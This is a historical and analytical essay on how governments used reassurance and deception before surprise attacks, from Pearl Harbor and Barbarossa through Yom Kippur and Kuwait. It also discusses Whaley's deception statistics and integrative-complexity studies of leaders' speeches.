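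In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the Americans had plenty of signals pointing to Hawaii but lost them in the noise. In January 1941 Grew passed on a rumour that Japan was planning a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and naval intelligence dismissed it. In September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of the harbour, but it was asking about ships in many ports. *Washington v Tokyo*, ibiblio's dated index of the documents, lists a February 1941 request to Tokyo's Vancouver office for the positions and movements of Canada's Pacific fleet. Without knowing the outcome, an officer reading both requests could not have seen that the one to Honolulu mattered much more. Wohlstetter also showed how secrecy made things worse. A few officials in Washington saw the decrypts briefly and handed them back, and the commanders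 in Hawaii did not see them at all.

David Kahn, a historian of codes, later objected that the Americans had too few signals rather than too much noise, because no decrypt they read before the attack mentioned a raid on Pearl Harbor. He had a good case, since the most revealing messages were in a naval code that the Americans could not yet read properly. Translations published by the U.S. Navy include orders from late October 1941 for tankers to fit gear for refuelling other ships under way, and to exercise with the carriers. The fleet would have had little need for such practice to attack the Philippines, so the messages would have been strong evidence that it was preparing for a long voyage. The U.S. Naval Institute's 1983 critique, *Remember Pearl Harbor*, adds that Washington was relying on bombers based in the Philippines to deter Japan, which would help explain why officials kept focusing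 on the islands.

On either view, Japan's diplomatic reassurance contributed very little to the surprise. It was meant to hide the decision to go to war, which the Americans knew about. They did not know the target, which the Japanese concealed with radio silence, an empty route across the north Pacific and some displays of routine. In one such display, the liner *Tatsuta Maru* left Yokohama on 2 December for the American west coast to exchange stranded civilians, and it turned round in mid-ocean once the war had begun.

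Whaley, who had counted deceptions across many wars in *Stratagem* (1969), thought Wohlstetter's explanation did not fit the Soviet case. In *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) he listed more than eighty warnings and argued that Stalin was confident rather than confused, because the Germans had given him a false explanation that fitted the evidence. A journal review at the time contrasted this with the two usual accounts, which blamed incompetent Soviet intelligence or, following Khrushchev, Stalin's refusal to listen. Whaley's strongest argument is that foreign services were wrong too. Until a few weeks before the invasion, British intelligence also expected Hitler to make demands first, even though its officers could disagree without fear of being shot.

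Murphy, using Soviet documents that Whaley never saw, puts the blame back on Stalin. James Barros and Richard Gregor take a position in between. According to PaperBackSwap's summary of their *Double Deception*, Stalin's wish to avoid a war made him believe Hitler's deception more readily than he should have. This seems right, and it fits most of what Whaley found. The Germans offered a false explanation, and Stalin, who knew how badly the purges had damaged his army, had good reason to want it to be true. His officials then learned to send him reports that agreed with it. British intelligence, which had no such motive, changed its mind in early June.

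So Wohlstetter's account, with Kahn's correction, fits Pearl Harbor, and Whaley's fits Barbarossa. The two failures call for different remedies. Better sorting and wider sharing of the evidence might have helped Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet in Hawaii, but Stalin already had the evidence and had an explanation for each new piece of it. He needed to test his assumption that Hitler would make demands before attacking, for instance by setting a date in May by which the demands should have arrived and preparing for an invasion if they had not.

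## Surprise attacks from Korea to Kuwait, 1950 to 1990

Nine years after the German invasion, Stalin helped plan a surprise attack himself. Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, came to Moscow in April 1950 to win Stalin's approval for invading the South. According to the Soviet record of their talks, Stalin advised him to move his troops up to the border, propose peaceful unification, which the South would certainly refuse, and then attack.

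### Korea, Hungary and Sinai

Kim followed this advice fairly closely. On 7 June North Korea proposed elections across the peninsula in early August, on terms that excluded the South's president, Syngman Rhee. South Korea arrested the three envoys who carried the proposal over the border. On 19 June the North suggested merging the two parliaments. Its divisions had been moving up to the border since 12 June, under orders that described the move as manoeuvres. They attacked on 25 June.

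Hardly anybody in Seoul or Washington thought the North's peace offers were sincere. But the offers fitted American officials' belief that the North would keep trying to bring Rhee down with propaganda and guerrillas. South Korean ministers had warned of an invasion that spring, and the Americans suspected them of trying to get more weapons. On 19 June the CIA judged that the North was able to take Seoul but did not forecast that it would try. The South Korean army ended an alert on the night of the 23rd and let many of its soldiers go on leave. The rejected offers were more useful to Kim after the war began, when he claimed that the South had refused peace and then started the war.

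In Hungary in 1956 the Soviet government used talks to capture the other side's negotiators. On 30 October, a week into a popular uprising, it said it was ready to discuss withdrawing its troops. The offer may have been sincere, because the leaders in Moscow did not decide to crush the uprising until the next day. Soviet units left Budapest while fresh divisions crossed the border. The prime minister, Imre Nagy, demanded an explanation from the Soviet ambassador, Yuri Andropov, who told him that the new troops had come to protect the withdrawal. Nagy did not believe him, and on 1 November he took Hungary out of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance.

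Nagy still sent his defence minister, Pál Maléter, to negotiate the withdrawal on 3 November. The Soviet generals asked for a ceremonial farewell and the repair of damaged Soviet monuments, as if they expected to leave. That night the talks moved to a Soviet base at Tököl, south of Budapest, where the head of the KGB, Ivan Serov, walked in with armed men and arrested the Hungarians. Soviet tanks attacked the capital before dawn. Nagy had little choice but to negotiate, since refusing would have given Moscow an excuse to attack and his army could not have won anyway.

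Israel misled Egypt in June 1967 mainly about timing. Egypt had moved about 100,000 men into the Sinai peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea, so both governments knew war was possible. On 3 June the new Israeli defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told reporters that it was too late to respond to the blockade with force and too early to judge what diplomacy might achieve. Newspapers showed Israeli soldiers on leave at the beach. The cabinet voted for war the next day, and on the morning of 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

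The Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said later that he had warned his officers on 2 June to expect an attack within days. If so, they took little notice. His commander-in-chief was flying to Sinai when the Israelis struck, and Egyptian gunners had orders to hold their fire while he was in the air. Nasser was also about to send his vice-president to Washington, and had some reason to think Israel would wait for the visit. Dayan's remark and the beach photographs did little to reduce Israel's readiness, since the few thousand soldiers on leave could return to their units within hours.

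### Sadat's limited war

In the 1967 war, Israel took Sinai, as far as the Suez Canal, from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. Anwar Sadat, who succeeded Nasser in 1970, could not reconquer Sinai. Sheafer, in *Sadat's War Strategy*, describes how Sadat instead chose a limited war for political gains. His army would cross the canal and seize a strip about ten kilometres deep, roughly the area that missiles on the Egyptian bank could protect from Israeli aircraft. Syria would attack the Golan at the same time. Sadat expected the fighting to push the United States and the Soviet Union to make Israel negotiate.

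Before the 1973 war, Israeli Military Intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had the air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis call this assumption "the conception". It made sense if Egypt meant to retake the whole of Sinai, because its army would then have to leave the cover of its missiles, but Egypt planned a more limited war. The assumption was also supported by a well-placed source. Ashraf Marwan, Nasser's son-in-law and an aide to Sadat, was spying for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and had supplied documents on the long-range weapons that Egypt wanted from Moscow before it would fight.

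The assumption stopped being true in October 1972, when Sadat told his generals to prepare for war with what they had and dismissed a war minister who objected. Israeli officials thought the dismissal an ominous sign, according to *December 1972*, the Israel State Archives' introduction to the cabinet papers. But they did not connect it with the aircraft. Hitler's honest denial of May 1938 had misled people in a similar way, because they went on believing it after his plans changed.

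Israelis also drew comfort from a quarrel between Egypt and the Soviet Union. In July 1972 Sadat expelled some 15,000 Soviet military advisers, mainly because Moscow was holding back weapons. That December the head of Military Intelligence, Major-General Eli Zeira, told ministers that losing the Soviet experts had shaken Egypt's confidence in its own strength. But the expulsion had also weakened Moscow's hold on Egypt. At a General Staff meeting in April 1973 one speaker, most likely Zeira, said that if the Egyptians decided to fight, they would do so even if the Russians said no. *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*, an article from the Israeli security institute INSS, quotes the remark but concludes that most Israeli leaders still counted on Moscow to hold Egypt back. In a speech that July, Dayan took comfort from the recent meeting between President Nixon and the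 Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and thought the superpowers would handle the Middle East by talking.

### Threats that wore out

Unlike Hitler, who had promised peace before attacking, Sadat threatened war for three years, and meant it at least some of the time. He announced that 1971 would be the "year of decision", but the year passed without war. In The Cairo Review (2023), a former member of the Soviet embassy in Cairo recalls that Sadat kept calling war inevitable in 1972 and 1973, and says Moscow predicted the timing correctly. In April 1973 Sadat told the American magazine *Newsweek* that he was mobilising in earnest for a battle that was now inevitable. By then most Israelis thought such talk was meant for Egyptians.

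In November 1972 the Mossad's sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Zeira put the chance of an attempt to cross the canal at "close to zero". Prime Minister Golda Meir was less sure, and told her cabinet, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Sadat then dropped the plan, and Zeira seemed to have been right.

New warnings came in the spring of 1973, this time of war in May. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* reports that Zeira told ministers on 24 April that the warnings came from authorised sources, but that he still thought an attack in May very unlikely. Dayan and the chief of staff, Lieutenant-General David Elazar, put the army on a higher alert, which lasted into August. Again no attack came, which made Elazar look too easily alarmed and Zeira look wise. This mattered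 in October, when the two of them had to judge the same kind of evidence.

Sadat claimed in his memoirs that he had never intended to fight in May and had staged the scare to deceive Israel. He also said that Dayan, asked why he had not mobilised in October, replied that Sadat had already made him do it twice, at a cost of ten million dollars each time. Other estimates of the cost are several times higher. The claim about May deserves the same caution as Goebbels's account of 1933. Sadat may really have planned a spring attack and postponed it because Syria was not ready and he was waiting for Soviet weapons, though the effect on Israel was the same either way.

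Egypt also called up its reservists and sent them home more than twenty times in the first nine months of 1973. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace gives a rough idea of how much this should have reassured the Israelis. If something has failed to happen on *n* similar occasions, and nothing else is known, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(*n* + 2). By this rule, after 22 call-ups without a war, the chance that the next would bring one was 1 in 24, or about 4%.

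That is low, but not low enough to ignore. At Sadat's figure of ten million dollars each, 24 alerts would have cost 240 million dollars, and the reserves would have been in place for the one real attack. The war killed more than 2,200 Israeli soldiers and cost Israel, by the usual estimates, about a year's national output. Earlier mobilisation would have saved only part of this, but alerts were cheap by comparison. If Sadat quoted him fairly, Dayan was wrong to treat the money spent in May as wasted.

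### The routine of early October

Egypt brought its army up to the canal under cover of an exercise due to run from 1 to 7 October. HistoryNet notes that the exercise looked much like the army's usual autumn manoeuvres. The Egyptian press reported that officers could apply for leave to make the pilgrimage to Mecca. On 4 October the army made a show of releasing 20,000 reservists but kept the rest. On the day of the attack, Egyptian soldiers sat along the canal without helmets, and some fished.

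Egypt's diplomats also behaved as if nothing was about to happen. On 5 October the foreign minister, Mohamed el-Zayyat, met Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, in New York, and they discussed opening talks on a settlement after Israel's elections at the end of the month. El-Zayyat apparently did not know about the coming attack, which made him as convincing as the Japanese envoys had been before the attack on Hawaii. Sadat expected nothing from the talks, and Marwan told the Mossad that night that nobody in Egypt placed any hope in political contacts.

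The surprise of October 1973 owed a good deal to Israeli self-deception, as well as to the careful Egyptian plan that Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* credits for it. On 13 September Israeli pilots shot down twelve Syrian aircraft. When Syrian tanks then massed near the Golan, Israeli officers supposed that Syria feared another blow or wanted limited revenge, so Syria barely needed to hide the tanks. Prime Minister Golda Meir asked more than once why the Arabs should be so afraid of Israel. According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), her intelligence officers replied that "the Arabs are always apprehensive".

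### Hussein, Marwan and the Soviet aeroplanes

King Hussein of Jordan had lost territory to Israel in 1967 and wanted no part in another war. He had met Meir secretly for years. On 23 September 1973 he asked to see her urgently and offered to fly to Tel Aviv. *Revisiting the Hussein Warning to Golda Meir*, from the Middle East Institute, New Delhi, singles out the offer to travel as the unusual part of the request. They met two days later. He told her that a very sensitive source in Syria had reported that the Syrian army, under the guise of an exercise, was in position to attack. Meir asked whether Syria would fight without Egypt, and he said he thought the two would cooperate.

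Israeli officers listened from behind a one-way mirror. One of them, Zizi Kanizar of Military Intelligence, jumped up and exclaimed "War!", according to a security officer whose testimony Ynet reports. Hussein had added that nobody could be sure what the deployment meant. Kanizar's superiors concluded that Syria might at worst attempt a limited operation, and they did not discuss Hussein's remark about Egypt. A few days later Meir flew to a conference in Strasbourg.

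By 5 October Military Intelligence had several pieces of evidence and an explanation for most of them.

| What the Israelis knew | How Military Intelligence explained it |
|---|---|
| Egypt had massed nearly its whole army on the canal | An autumn exercise like earlier ones |
| Syria had massed its army near the Golan | Fear of Israel, or revenge for the aircraft lost in September |
| Hussein had warned that the two would act together | A Syrian raid at most |
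| Israel's most secret listening devices had picked up nothing | Egypt was not preparing for war |
| Soviet transport aircraft were landing in Egypt and Syria | No satisfactory explanation |

The Soviet aircraft deserved the most attention, because they were taking away the families of Soviet personnel. An exercise could explain the tanks and bridges, but not a hurried evacuation of families. If the Soviet Union would evacuate families before half of all wars but during only one exercise in a hundred, the evacuation has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the 4% chance of war estimated from the call-ups to 68%. Zeira admitted to the General Staff that day that he did not know why eleven of the aircraft had come, according to minutes described by Israel National News. He still told the generals that the chance of war was "lower than low" (The Times of Israel, 2020). Five of the six senior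 analysts of Egypt and Syria in his research department thought war was certain or very likely, but the department's paper that day rated the probability low.

The Wilson Quarterly (2014) summarises the Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph's argument that Israel's leaders put their faith in listening devices known as the "special means of collection". In Bar-Joseph's account, Zeira had not switched the devices on but let Dayan and Elazar think that he had, so the devices' silence was worthless as evidence.

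According to Even's (2019) study of the last thirty hours before the war, in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front on 5 October despite the low estimate of the likelihood of war. But he did not ask to mobilise the reserves, which made up most of the army. Meir asked the Americans to assure Egypt and Syria that Israel did not intend to attack. The message was suited to neighbours who feared an attack, but it did no more to prevent war than Stalin's grain deliveries to Germany had in June 1941.

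Marwan had sent word on 4 October that the Egyptian army would turn an exercise into an attack. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, received the message by telephone late at night, and his aide later testified that he was half asleep and did not take it in, JTA reports. Nobody told the prime minister's office. Zamir did fly to London to meet Marwan, and *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, from the Israel State Archives, contains the resulting telegram. In it, Marwan gave the date, 6 October, the ten-kilometre strip, the movement of warships to Libya and the flight of empty airliners to Benghazi. He put the likelihood of an attack at 99% because Sadat might still change his mind. He thought Israel might still prevent the war by publishing what it knew.

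Meir's military secretary woke her at ten to four in the morning with the news that an attack was coming. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* reports that Elazar wanted to call up the reserves on a large scale and strike first, while Dayan wanted a smaller call-up and no strike. Meir, who had no military training, sided with Elazar on the reserves but refused the strike, because Israel would need American weapons and could not risk looking like the aggressor. The Israelis expected the attack at six in the evening, but it began at two, while the cabinet was meeting. Meir told her ministers, "I am angry that they surprised us".

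### The Agranat Commission

The Agranat Commission (1974), led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, gave three reasons for the failure in its first findings, published that April: Military Intelligence clung to the conception after it had become obsolete, Zeira had promised the army that he could always give enough warning to mobilise, and his department explained away the reports that contradicted the conception. The commission found no grounds for so absolute a promise. Zeira, an Israeli general, believed what he promised, but it hurt Israel more than any other assurance in 1973, because the army had relied on it so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone.

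The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's deputy for research. It cleared Dayan, reasoning that a minister need not order precautions beyond those his generals proposed. Critics at the time thought this far too kind to the politicians, as described in JTA's *Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment*. Meir resigned within days, although the commission had praised her decision on the reserves.

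Later writers have questioned how rigid the conception was. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* traces the explanation to the commission itself and points out that planners need working assumptions. According to *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter fighters reached Egypt in April 1973 and so met the condition about air power. The government responded by ordering the army to be ready for war at the end of the summer. If this is right, the Israelis had already revised their assumption in the spring, and October is harder to excuse because they had the right date and then persuaded themselves it was wrong.

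Zeira later spread the claim that Marwan had been working for Egypt. Brookings' *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy* describes this as an attempt to shift the blame. Marwan fell to his death from a London balcony in 2007. In *A Question of Loyalty*, Bar-Joseph examined the arguments that Marwan was a double agent and found them groundless. In September 2025 the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth* reopened the case using unpublished intelligence files, as summarised in Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy*. The investigators concluded that from late August 1973 Marwan had attended meetings at which Sadat and the Syrian president set the date of the attack, while he gave Israel false dates. The Mossad called this baseless.

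The new evidence raises a difficulty. In the London telegram Marwan said that Sadat had chosen the date on 25 September and told nobody. If Marwan had been at the August meeting, that was a lie. But a frightened spy who had kept quiet for a month would also have wanted to hide the delay. Egypt would have been taking an odd risk by letting a double agent reveal the day and the plan some fourteen hours before the attack. The warning let Israel start mobilising that morning, and the first reserve units reached the Golan just in time to stop the Syrians. Marwan was probably a real spy, though he was not entirely honest.

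### Saddam Hussein's promise, July 1990

In July 1990 the Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein, accused Kuwait of stealing Iraqi oil and driving down the price, and moved his army to the border. By the end of the month he had roughly 100,000 men there. On 24 July the United States sent refuelling aircraft and warships to exercise with the United Arab Emirates, which Iraq had also threatened. The next day Saddam summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie. According to her cable, discussed in *Glaspie Memo Vindicates Her, Shows Saddam's Thinking* (Cole, 2011), she asked him directly what the troops were for. A US Navy chronology released by the US Department of Defense (1996) says that he "expresses Iraq's peaceful intentions".

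In ADST's *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, her deputy, Joseph Wilson, recalls her telling him Saddam had promised that Iraq would take no military action "so long as there is a negotiation process ongoing". Saddam had just told the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak, the same thing by telephone. When Glaspie offered to cancel her summer leave, Saddam told her to go. Arab governments assured the Americans that he was bluffing and advised Kuwait not to mass its own troops in case it provoked him. A Kuwaiti official's account for the Washington Institute shows that Kuwait took his word as a serious commitment.

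On 29 July Glaspie recommended leaving the matter to Arab diplomacy, though she warned that Washington would have "to swallow our distaste at the Iraqi protection racket". That phrase, from the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *George Bush (Sr) Library*, reflects the theory almost everyone held, that Saddam wanted money and was using his army to get it. The troops and the promise both fit that theory, just as German troops and assurances had fit Stalin's expectation of an ultimatum. Charles Allen, the CIA's senior officer for warning, looked instead at what the troops could do, and on the day of Glaspie's meeting he put the chance of an Iraqi attack at better than 60%.

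Iraqi and Kuwaiti officials met in Jeddah on 31 July, and the talks broke down the next day. Iraq invaded at two in the morning on 2 August. When Wilson protested that Saddam had broken his word, the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, replied that the promise had lasted only as long as the negotiations, which had failed. Wilson thought Aziz was improvising, and answered that one failed session did not mean the whole process had failed. Saddam had kept for himself the right to decide when the talks were over, so his promise offered about as little protection as Hitler's pledge to respect Locarno as long as others did.

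Many Americans blamed Glaspie for telling Saddam that Washington took no side in Arab border disputes. John Kelly, the assistant secretary of state responsible at the time, believed Saddam had already made up his mind and no ambassador could have changed it. Glaspie told the Senate in 1991 that virtually every government had misjudged Saddam, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Glaspie Says She Warned Hussein on Kuwait Issue*.

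### Sadat in Jerusalem, November 1977

On 9 November 1977, four years after the October war, Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he was ready to go to Jerusalem and speak to the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, invited him. On the 15th the Israeli chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned in *Yedioth Ahronoth* that if Sadat was planning another deception like that of 1973, Israel could see through it. Gur said that the Egyptian army was preparing for a war in 1978. The defence minister, Ezer Weizman, was furious with him for speaking out.

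Gur had reason to be suspicious. Sadat had used diplomacy as cover before, and an army that prepares for war in case talks fail looks much like one that means to start it. Begin had also apparently kept from the generals a secret meeting in Morocco that September between Dayan, by then foreign minister, and one of Sadat's deputies. But Gur does not seem to have considered that, if Sadat was planning another surprise attack, the visit would drive away his main ally. In 1973 Sadat had depended on Syria to force Israel to fight on two fronts. He flew to Damascus to explain his plan before going to Jerusalem, and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, rejected it outright. Sadat's own foreign minister resigned over it.

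Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that Gur had put the chance of an Egyptian attack in 1978 at 30%, and that one in ten leaders who wanted peace would have offered to make such a visit, but only one in a hundred who were planning a war. The offer should then have cut his estimate to about 4%. A speech in Cairo about wanting peace would hardly have changed his estimate.

Sadat landed on 19 November 1977 and told the Knesset the next day that he had come "to shape a new life and to establish peace". Egypt and Israel signed a treaty in March 1979, and by April 1982 Israel had handed back Sinai. The Arab League suspended Egypt, and in October 1981 Islamist soldiers shot Sadat dead at a parade marking the anniversary of the 1973 canal crossing. Begin had been able to test the offer with almost no military risk, because he could receive Sadat in Jerusalem without moving any tanks away from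 the front.

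## Counting deceptions and measuring leaders' language, 1969 to 2022

When General Gur had to judge Sadat's offer in November 1977, he could not look up how often attackers had made such offers. The closest source was *Stratagem*, the catalogue of surprise and deception that Whaley completed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969. Whaley wanted to find out how many surprises fitted Wohlstetter's theory of noise and how many owed more to deliberate deception. In the 1970s psychologists began to look for signs of a coming war in the way leaders spoke.

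### Whaley's 168 operations

Whaley covered 16 wars fought between 1914 and 1968. He listed all 68 cases he could find of strategic surprise or deception at the opening of a war, campaign or major battle, and added 47 smaller, tactical examples. For contrast, he picked 53 operations for which he had specific evidence that neither side used deception or suffered surprise. He worked entirely from published sources and never had to use his top-secret clearance.

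He defined deception by what the deceiver was trying to do and surprise by what the victim had failed to expect, so his data could include failed deceptions and surprises that involved no deception. He also recorded whether the victim was wrong about the attacker's intention, timing, place, strength or style of attack, and measured the intensity of a surprise by how many of the five the victim got wrong. *Tactical Military Deception* (Van Vleet, 1985), a US Army officer's thesis that re-analysed the data, reports up to 41 coded characteristics for each operation.

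Both men rightly refused to run significance tests on these numbers. Such tests estimate how easily chance could produce a pattern in a random sample, and none of Whaley's lists was one. He meant the strategic list to be complete and chose the other two by hand.

### Deception, surprise and casualties

Attackers achieved surprise in about 90% of the operations in which Whaley found deception and in 36% of those in which he found none. The 36% depends on how many operations with neither deception nor surprise he chose to include. He counted 30 surprises without deception and 53 operations with neither. If he had included 500 operations with neither, the figure would have been about 6%. He warns that such operations are badly under-represented.

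That flaw understates the advantage of deceivers, but another probably exaggerates it. Only six of his cases came to him already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule of thumb to look for "even faint hints" of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is a sensible way to find deceptions, but it mostly finds the ones that worked. If a general set up a few dummy tanks that fooled nobody, and the battle went as everyone expected, the case was unlikely to be counted.

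Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, tried to avoid the problem by drawing 40 historical battles at random. He found deception in 30% to 53% of them, a wide range that presumably reflects battles where the evidence was unclear. Even the top of that range is far below earlier estimates, which were above 80%. Forty battles is a small sample, but random selection is the right method for estimating how common deception is.

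Casualties were easier to count. In 87 operations with surprise, the attacker inflicted an average of 14.5 casualties for each one it suffered, compared with 1.7 in 51 operations without surprise. A few mass surrenders produced much of that gap, so Whaley removed the most extreme tenth of the cases and recalculated.

| What the initiator achieved | Operations | Enemy casualties for each of its own |
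|---|---|---|
| Deception and surprise | 59 | 6.3 |
| Surprise without deception | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception without surprise | 5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

These are averages of ratios, which slightly favour the attacker. If one attacker inflicts twice the casualties it suffers and another inflicts half, their ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, even though the two results are equal and opposite. Whaley says that totalling the casualties first would have widened the gap further, so the averaging did not create it.

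Surprise was also associated with victory. The attacker was defeated in 35 of the 59 operations without surprise, but in only one of the 50 in which the victim was wrong on at least three of the five points. Some of this difference must come from the commanders' skill, since a general who can deceive the enemy is probably good at other things too. Whaley concedes the possibility, and his figures cannot separate the effect of surprise from that of skill. Still, a government planning an attack could reasonably conclude from these figures that a deception that took few resources was worth attempting.

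By 1979 Whaley had enlarged the database to 232 battles in 20 wars up to 1973. The political scientist Ronald Sherwin published an analysis of its 93 strategic cases in 1982. According to the table that Van Vleet reproduces, 76 of the 93 involved deception, and all 76 led to surprise. Of the 17 without deception, 11 did. The perfect record for deception is hard to believe, because the 1969 list had included seven strategic deceptions that did not produce surprise, and Whaley's notes describe how the Americans saw through a primitive Japanese deception before the battle of Midway in 1942 and set an ambush. He must have reclassified or dropped such cases after 1969. When he wrote a new introduction to *Stratagem* in 2007, he knew of three substantial analyses of his data and no real attempt to replicate it.

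### How much of this is about reassurance

Most cases in the catalogue are battles in wars that had already begun. Only about fifteen of the 68 strategic cases were attacks on a country the attacker was not already fighting, including Pearl Harbor, Korea in 1950, Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the invasions of Poland, Norway and the Soviet Union. When the British deceived Rommel about El Alamein in 1942, for example, they did not need to convince him that Britain wanted peace.

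Whaley counted 32 strategic cases with troop movements that simulated an attack somewhere else, 32 with dummy installations, 20 with planted press stories or public announcements, and 13 with deceptive negotiations. Only one of the 45 tactical examples in the same tally involved negotiations. Victims were wrong about the place of attack in 47 strategic cases and about the attacker's intention in 29. Not all of those 29 concerned the choice between peace and war, because he counted as intention any doubt over whether the enemy would act at all, including whether Rommel would counterattack in the desert.

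He also left out some of the century's most successful reassurances. His list goes from a battle in the Spanish Civil War in July 1938 to a Soviet offensive against the Japanese in August 1939. It omits Germany's takeovers of Austria, the Sudetenland and Prague around that time, because nobody fought a battle there. If deceptions were judged by their benefit, as Daniel and Herbig recommend, Hitler's assurances of September 1938 would rank near the top.

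Some of the findings do apply to governments at peace. About 44% of the 162 operations that had a planned date began late, and the true share may be higher, because Whaley counted an operation as on time when he lacked the data. Such delays help explain why many accurate warnings look wrong. Victims had received earlier false alarms in 17 of the 102 operations that achieved surprise, compared with 3 of the 61 that did not. In at least five of the 17, the informant had been right and the attacker had postponed, as Hitler did before invading Poland, the Low Countries, France and the Soviet Union. Analysts should therefore consider how often real attacks are delayed before they downgrade a source whose predicted date passes without an attack.

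In ten of his cases the victim obtained detailed papers about the attacker's plans. Five sets were forgeries or plants, and the victims believed all five. The other five were genuine, and the victims rejected four. They would have done better in these ten cases by believing the opposite of what they did. These results cannot be typical, because planted papers that nobody believed were less likely to end in surprise and so to get into the catalogue.

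### The missing assurances

The catalogue also leaves out every government that promised peace and kept its word. In the earlier example, 80% of attackers and 90% of peaceful governments gave an assurance, so an assurance was very slight evidence of peace. If only 40% of peaceful governments gave one, the same assurance would double the odds of attack and raise a 5% chance to about 9.5%. Further research on Hitler, Tojo and Saddam Hussein could not show which case is true, because the two cases differ only in how often governments that did not attack gave assurances.

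Sincere assurances are hard to collect because little happens after them. Historians have written thousands of pages on Hitler's promises to Czechoslovakia but very few on promises between neighbours who then stayed at peace. One remedy is to choose crises by how they began instead of how they ended. The International Crisis Behavior project, which the political scientist Michael Brecher founded in the 1970s, lists several hundred crises since the First World War, many of which ended without fighting. A researcher could draw a random sample from it, note who promised what, and only then look up who attacked.

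Even then, labelling would be hard, because a peaceful outcome does not prove that the promise was honest. Sadat ordered his army to attack at the end of 1972 and then dropped the plan, so a coder who looked only at the outcome would count Egypt as peaceful that winter. Misclassifying such cases would make false assurances look more like sincere ones than they were.

An early psychological study of leaders' language compared crises that led to war with crises that did not. Peter Suedfeld of the University of British Columbia and Philip Tetlock, then his student, published it in 1977. They found that governments' messages were simpler in the two crises that ended in war, in 1914 and 1950, than in the three that did not, over Morocco in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962.

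### Scoring a passage

They measured simplicity with a scale called integrative complexity, which runs from 1 to 7. A scorer looks for two things in a paragraph. Differentiation means recognising that an issue has more than one side or aspect. Integration means saying how those aspects bear on each other. Suppose that a foreign minister is speaking about a neighbour's dam on a shared river. (The passages are invented.)

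| Score | What the scorer looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One point of view | "The dam is theft. Our neighbour has broken its word before, and only firmness will stop it." |
| 3 | Two or more views, left side by side | "Our towns see the dam as a threat to their water. Farmers across the border see it as their only protection against drought." |
| 5 | A connection between them | "Each fear feeds the other, because the more water we store, the less they release. A guaranteed flow would let us both store less." |

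To score a 7, the minister would also have to place the bargain in a larger scheme, perhaps by explaining how it depended on trade and on politics in both capitals, and when it would stop working. Scorers give a 2, 4 or 6 to a passage that only hints at the next level. They train until they agree closely with experts. Where possible, they score randomly chosen paragraphs without knowing who spoke or when.

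The score does not depend on whether the message is friendly. "We want peace with our neighbour and always have" gets a 1, just like the passage about theft. Hitler's argument of May 1935 that conquest weakens the conqueror would probably score low as well, since he gave several reasons for a single point of view. If the method works, it provides an unusual kind of evidence about an assurance, because the scorer ignores what the speaker promises.

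### Speeches before wars and surprise attacks

Suedfeld, Tetlock and Carmenza Ramirez then studied speeches about the Middle East in the United Nations General Assembly from 1947 to 1976, a period that included the Arab–Israeli wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. They found that complexity fell in the run-up to war. This was much fairer than comparing five unrelated crises spread over half a century, because the speeches came from one forum, concerned one conflict and covered quiet years too.

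But it is unclear what the score was measuring. Egypt's foreign minister apparently did not know about the coming attack when he met Kissinger in October 1973, and ambassadors at the United Nations generally know less than their foreign ministers. A diplomat who does not know of a plan cannot reveal it through the structure of his sentences. The speeches may have become simpler because relations were getting worse and everyone, informed or not, was angrier and under more pressure. The score would still be useful as a measure of tension, but anyone could already see in May 1967 that the region was close to war.

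In *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, Suedfeld and Bluck (1988) scored the integrative complexity of documents from nine twentieth-century international crises that ended in a surprise attack. The attackers' complexity fell between three months and two to four weeks before the attack. The victims' complexity rose between two to four weeks and one week before the attack, then dropped to about the attackers' level on the day of the attack and just after it. The researchers suggested that a drop in an opponent's complexity might be one predictor of a strategic surprise.

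The timing makes psychological sense. A government that is still deciding has to weigh alternatives, and its public language may show this, but once it has decided it can stop weighing them. A victim who senses trouble but does not know what is coming has good reason to think harder about the other side, as the Soviet government seems to have done when it searched for an explanation of German behaviour in June 1941. But leaders may also simplify because they are tired, or because they have begun to prepare their own public for war, as Hitler told the German editors they must.

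The study's design has two weaknesses for predicting attacks. All nine crises ended in attack, so the study gives no rate of false alarms, and the contrast with peaceful crises has to come from the earlier work. The researchers also counted backwards from a known attack date, which an analyst reading a rival's speeches does not have. The analyst sees only fluctuating scores, on a scale where most political speeches score near the bottom, and has to decide whether a fall of perhaps half a point means anything.

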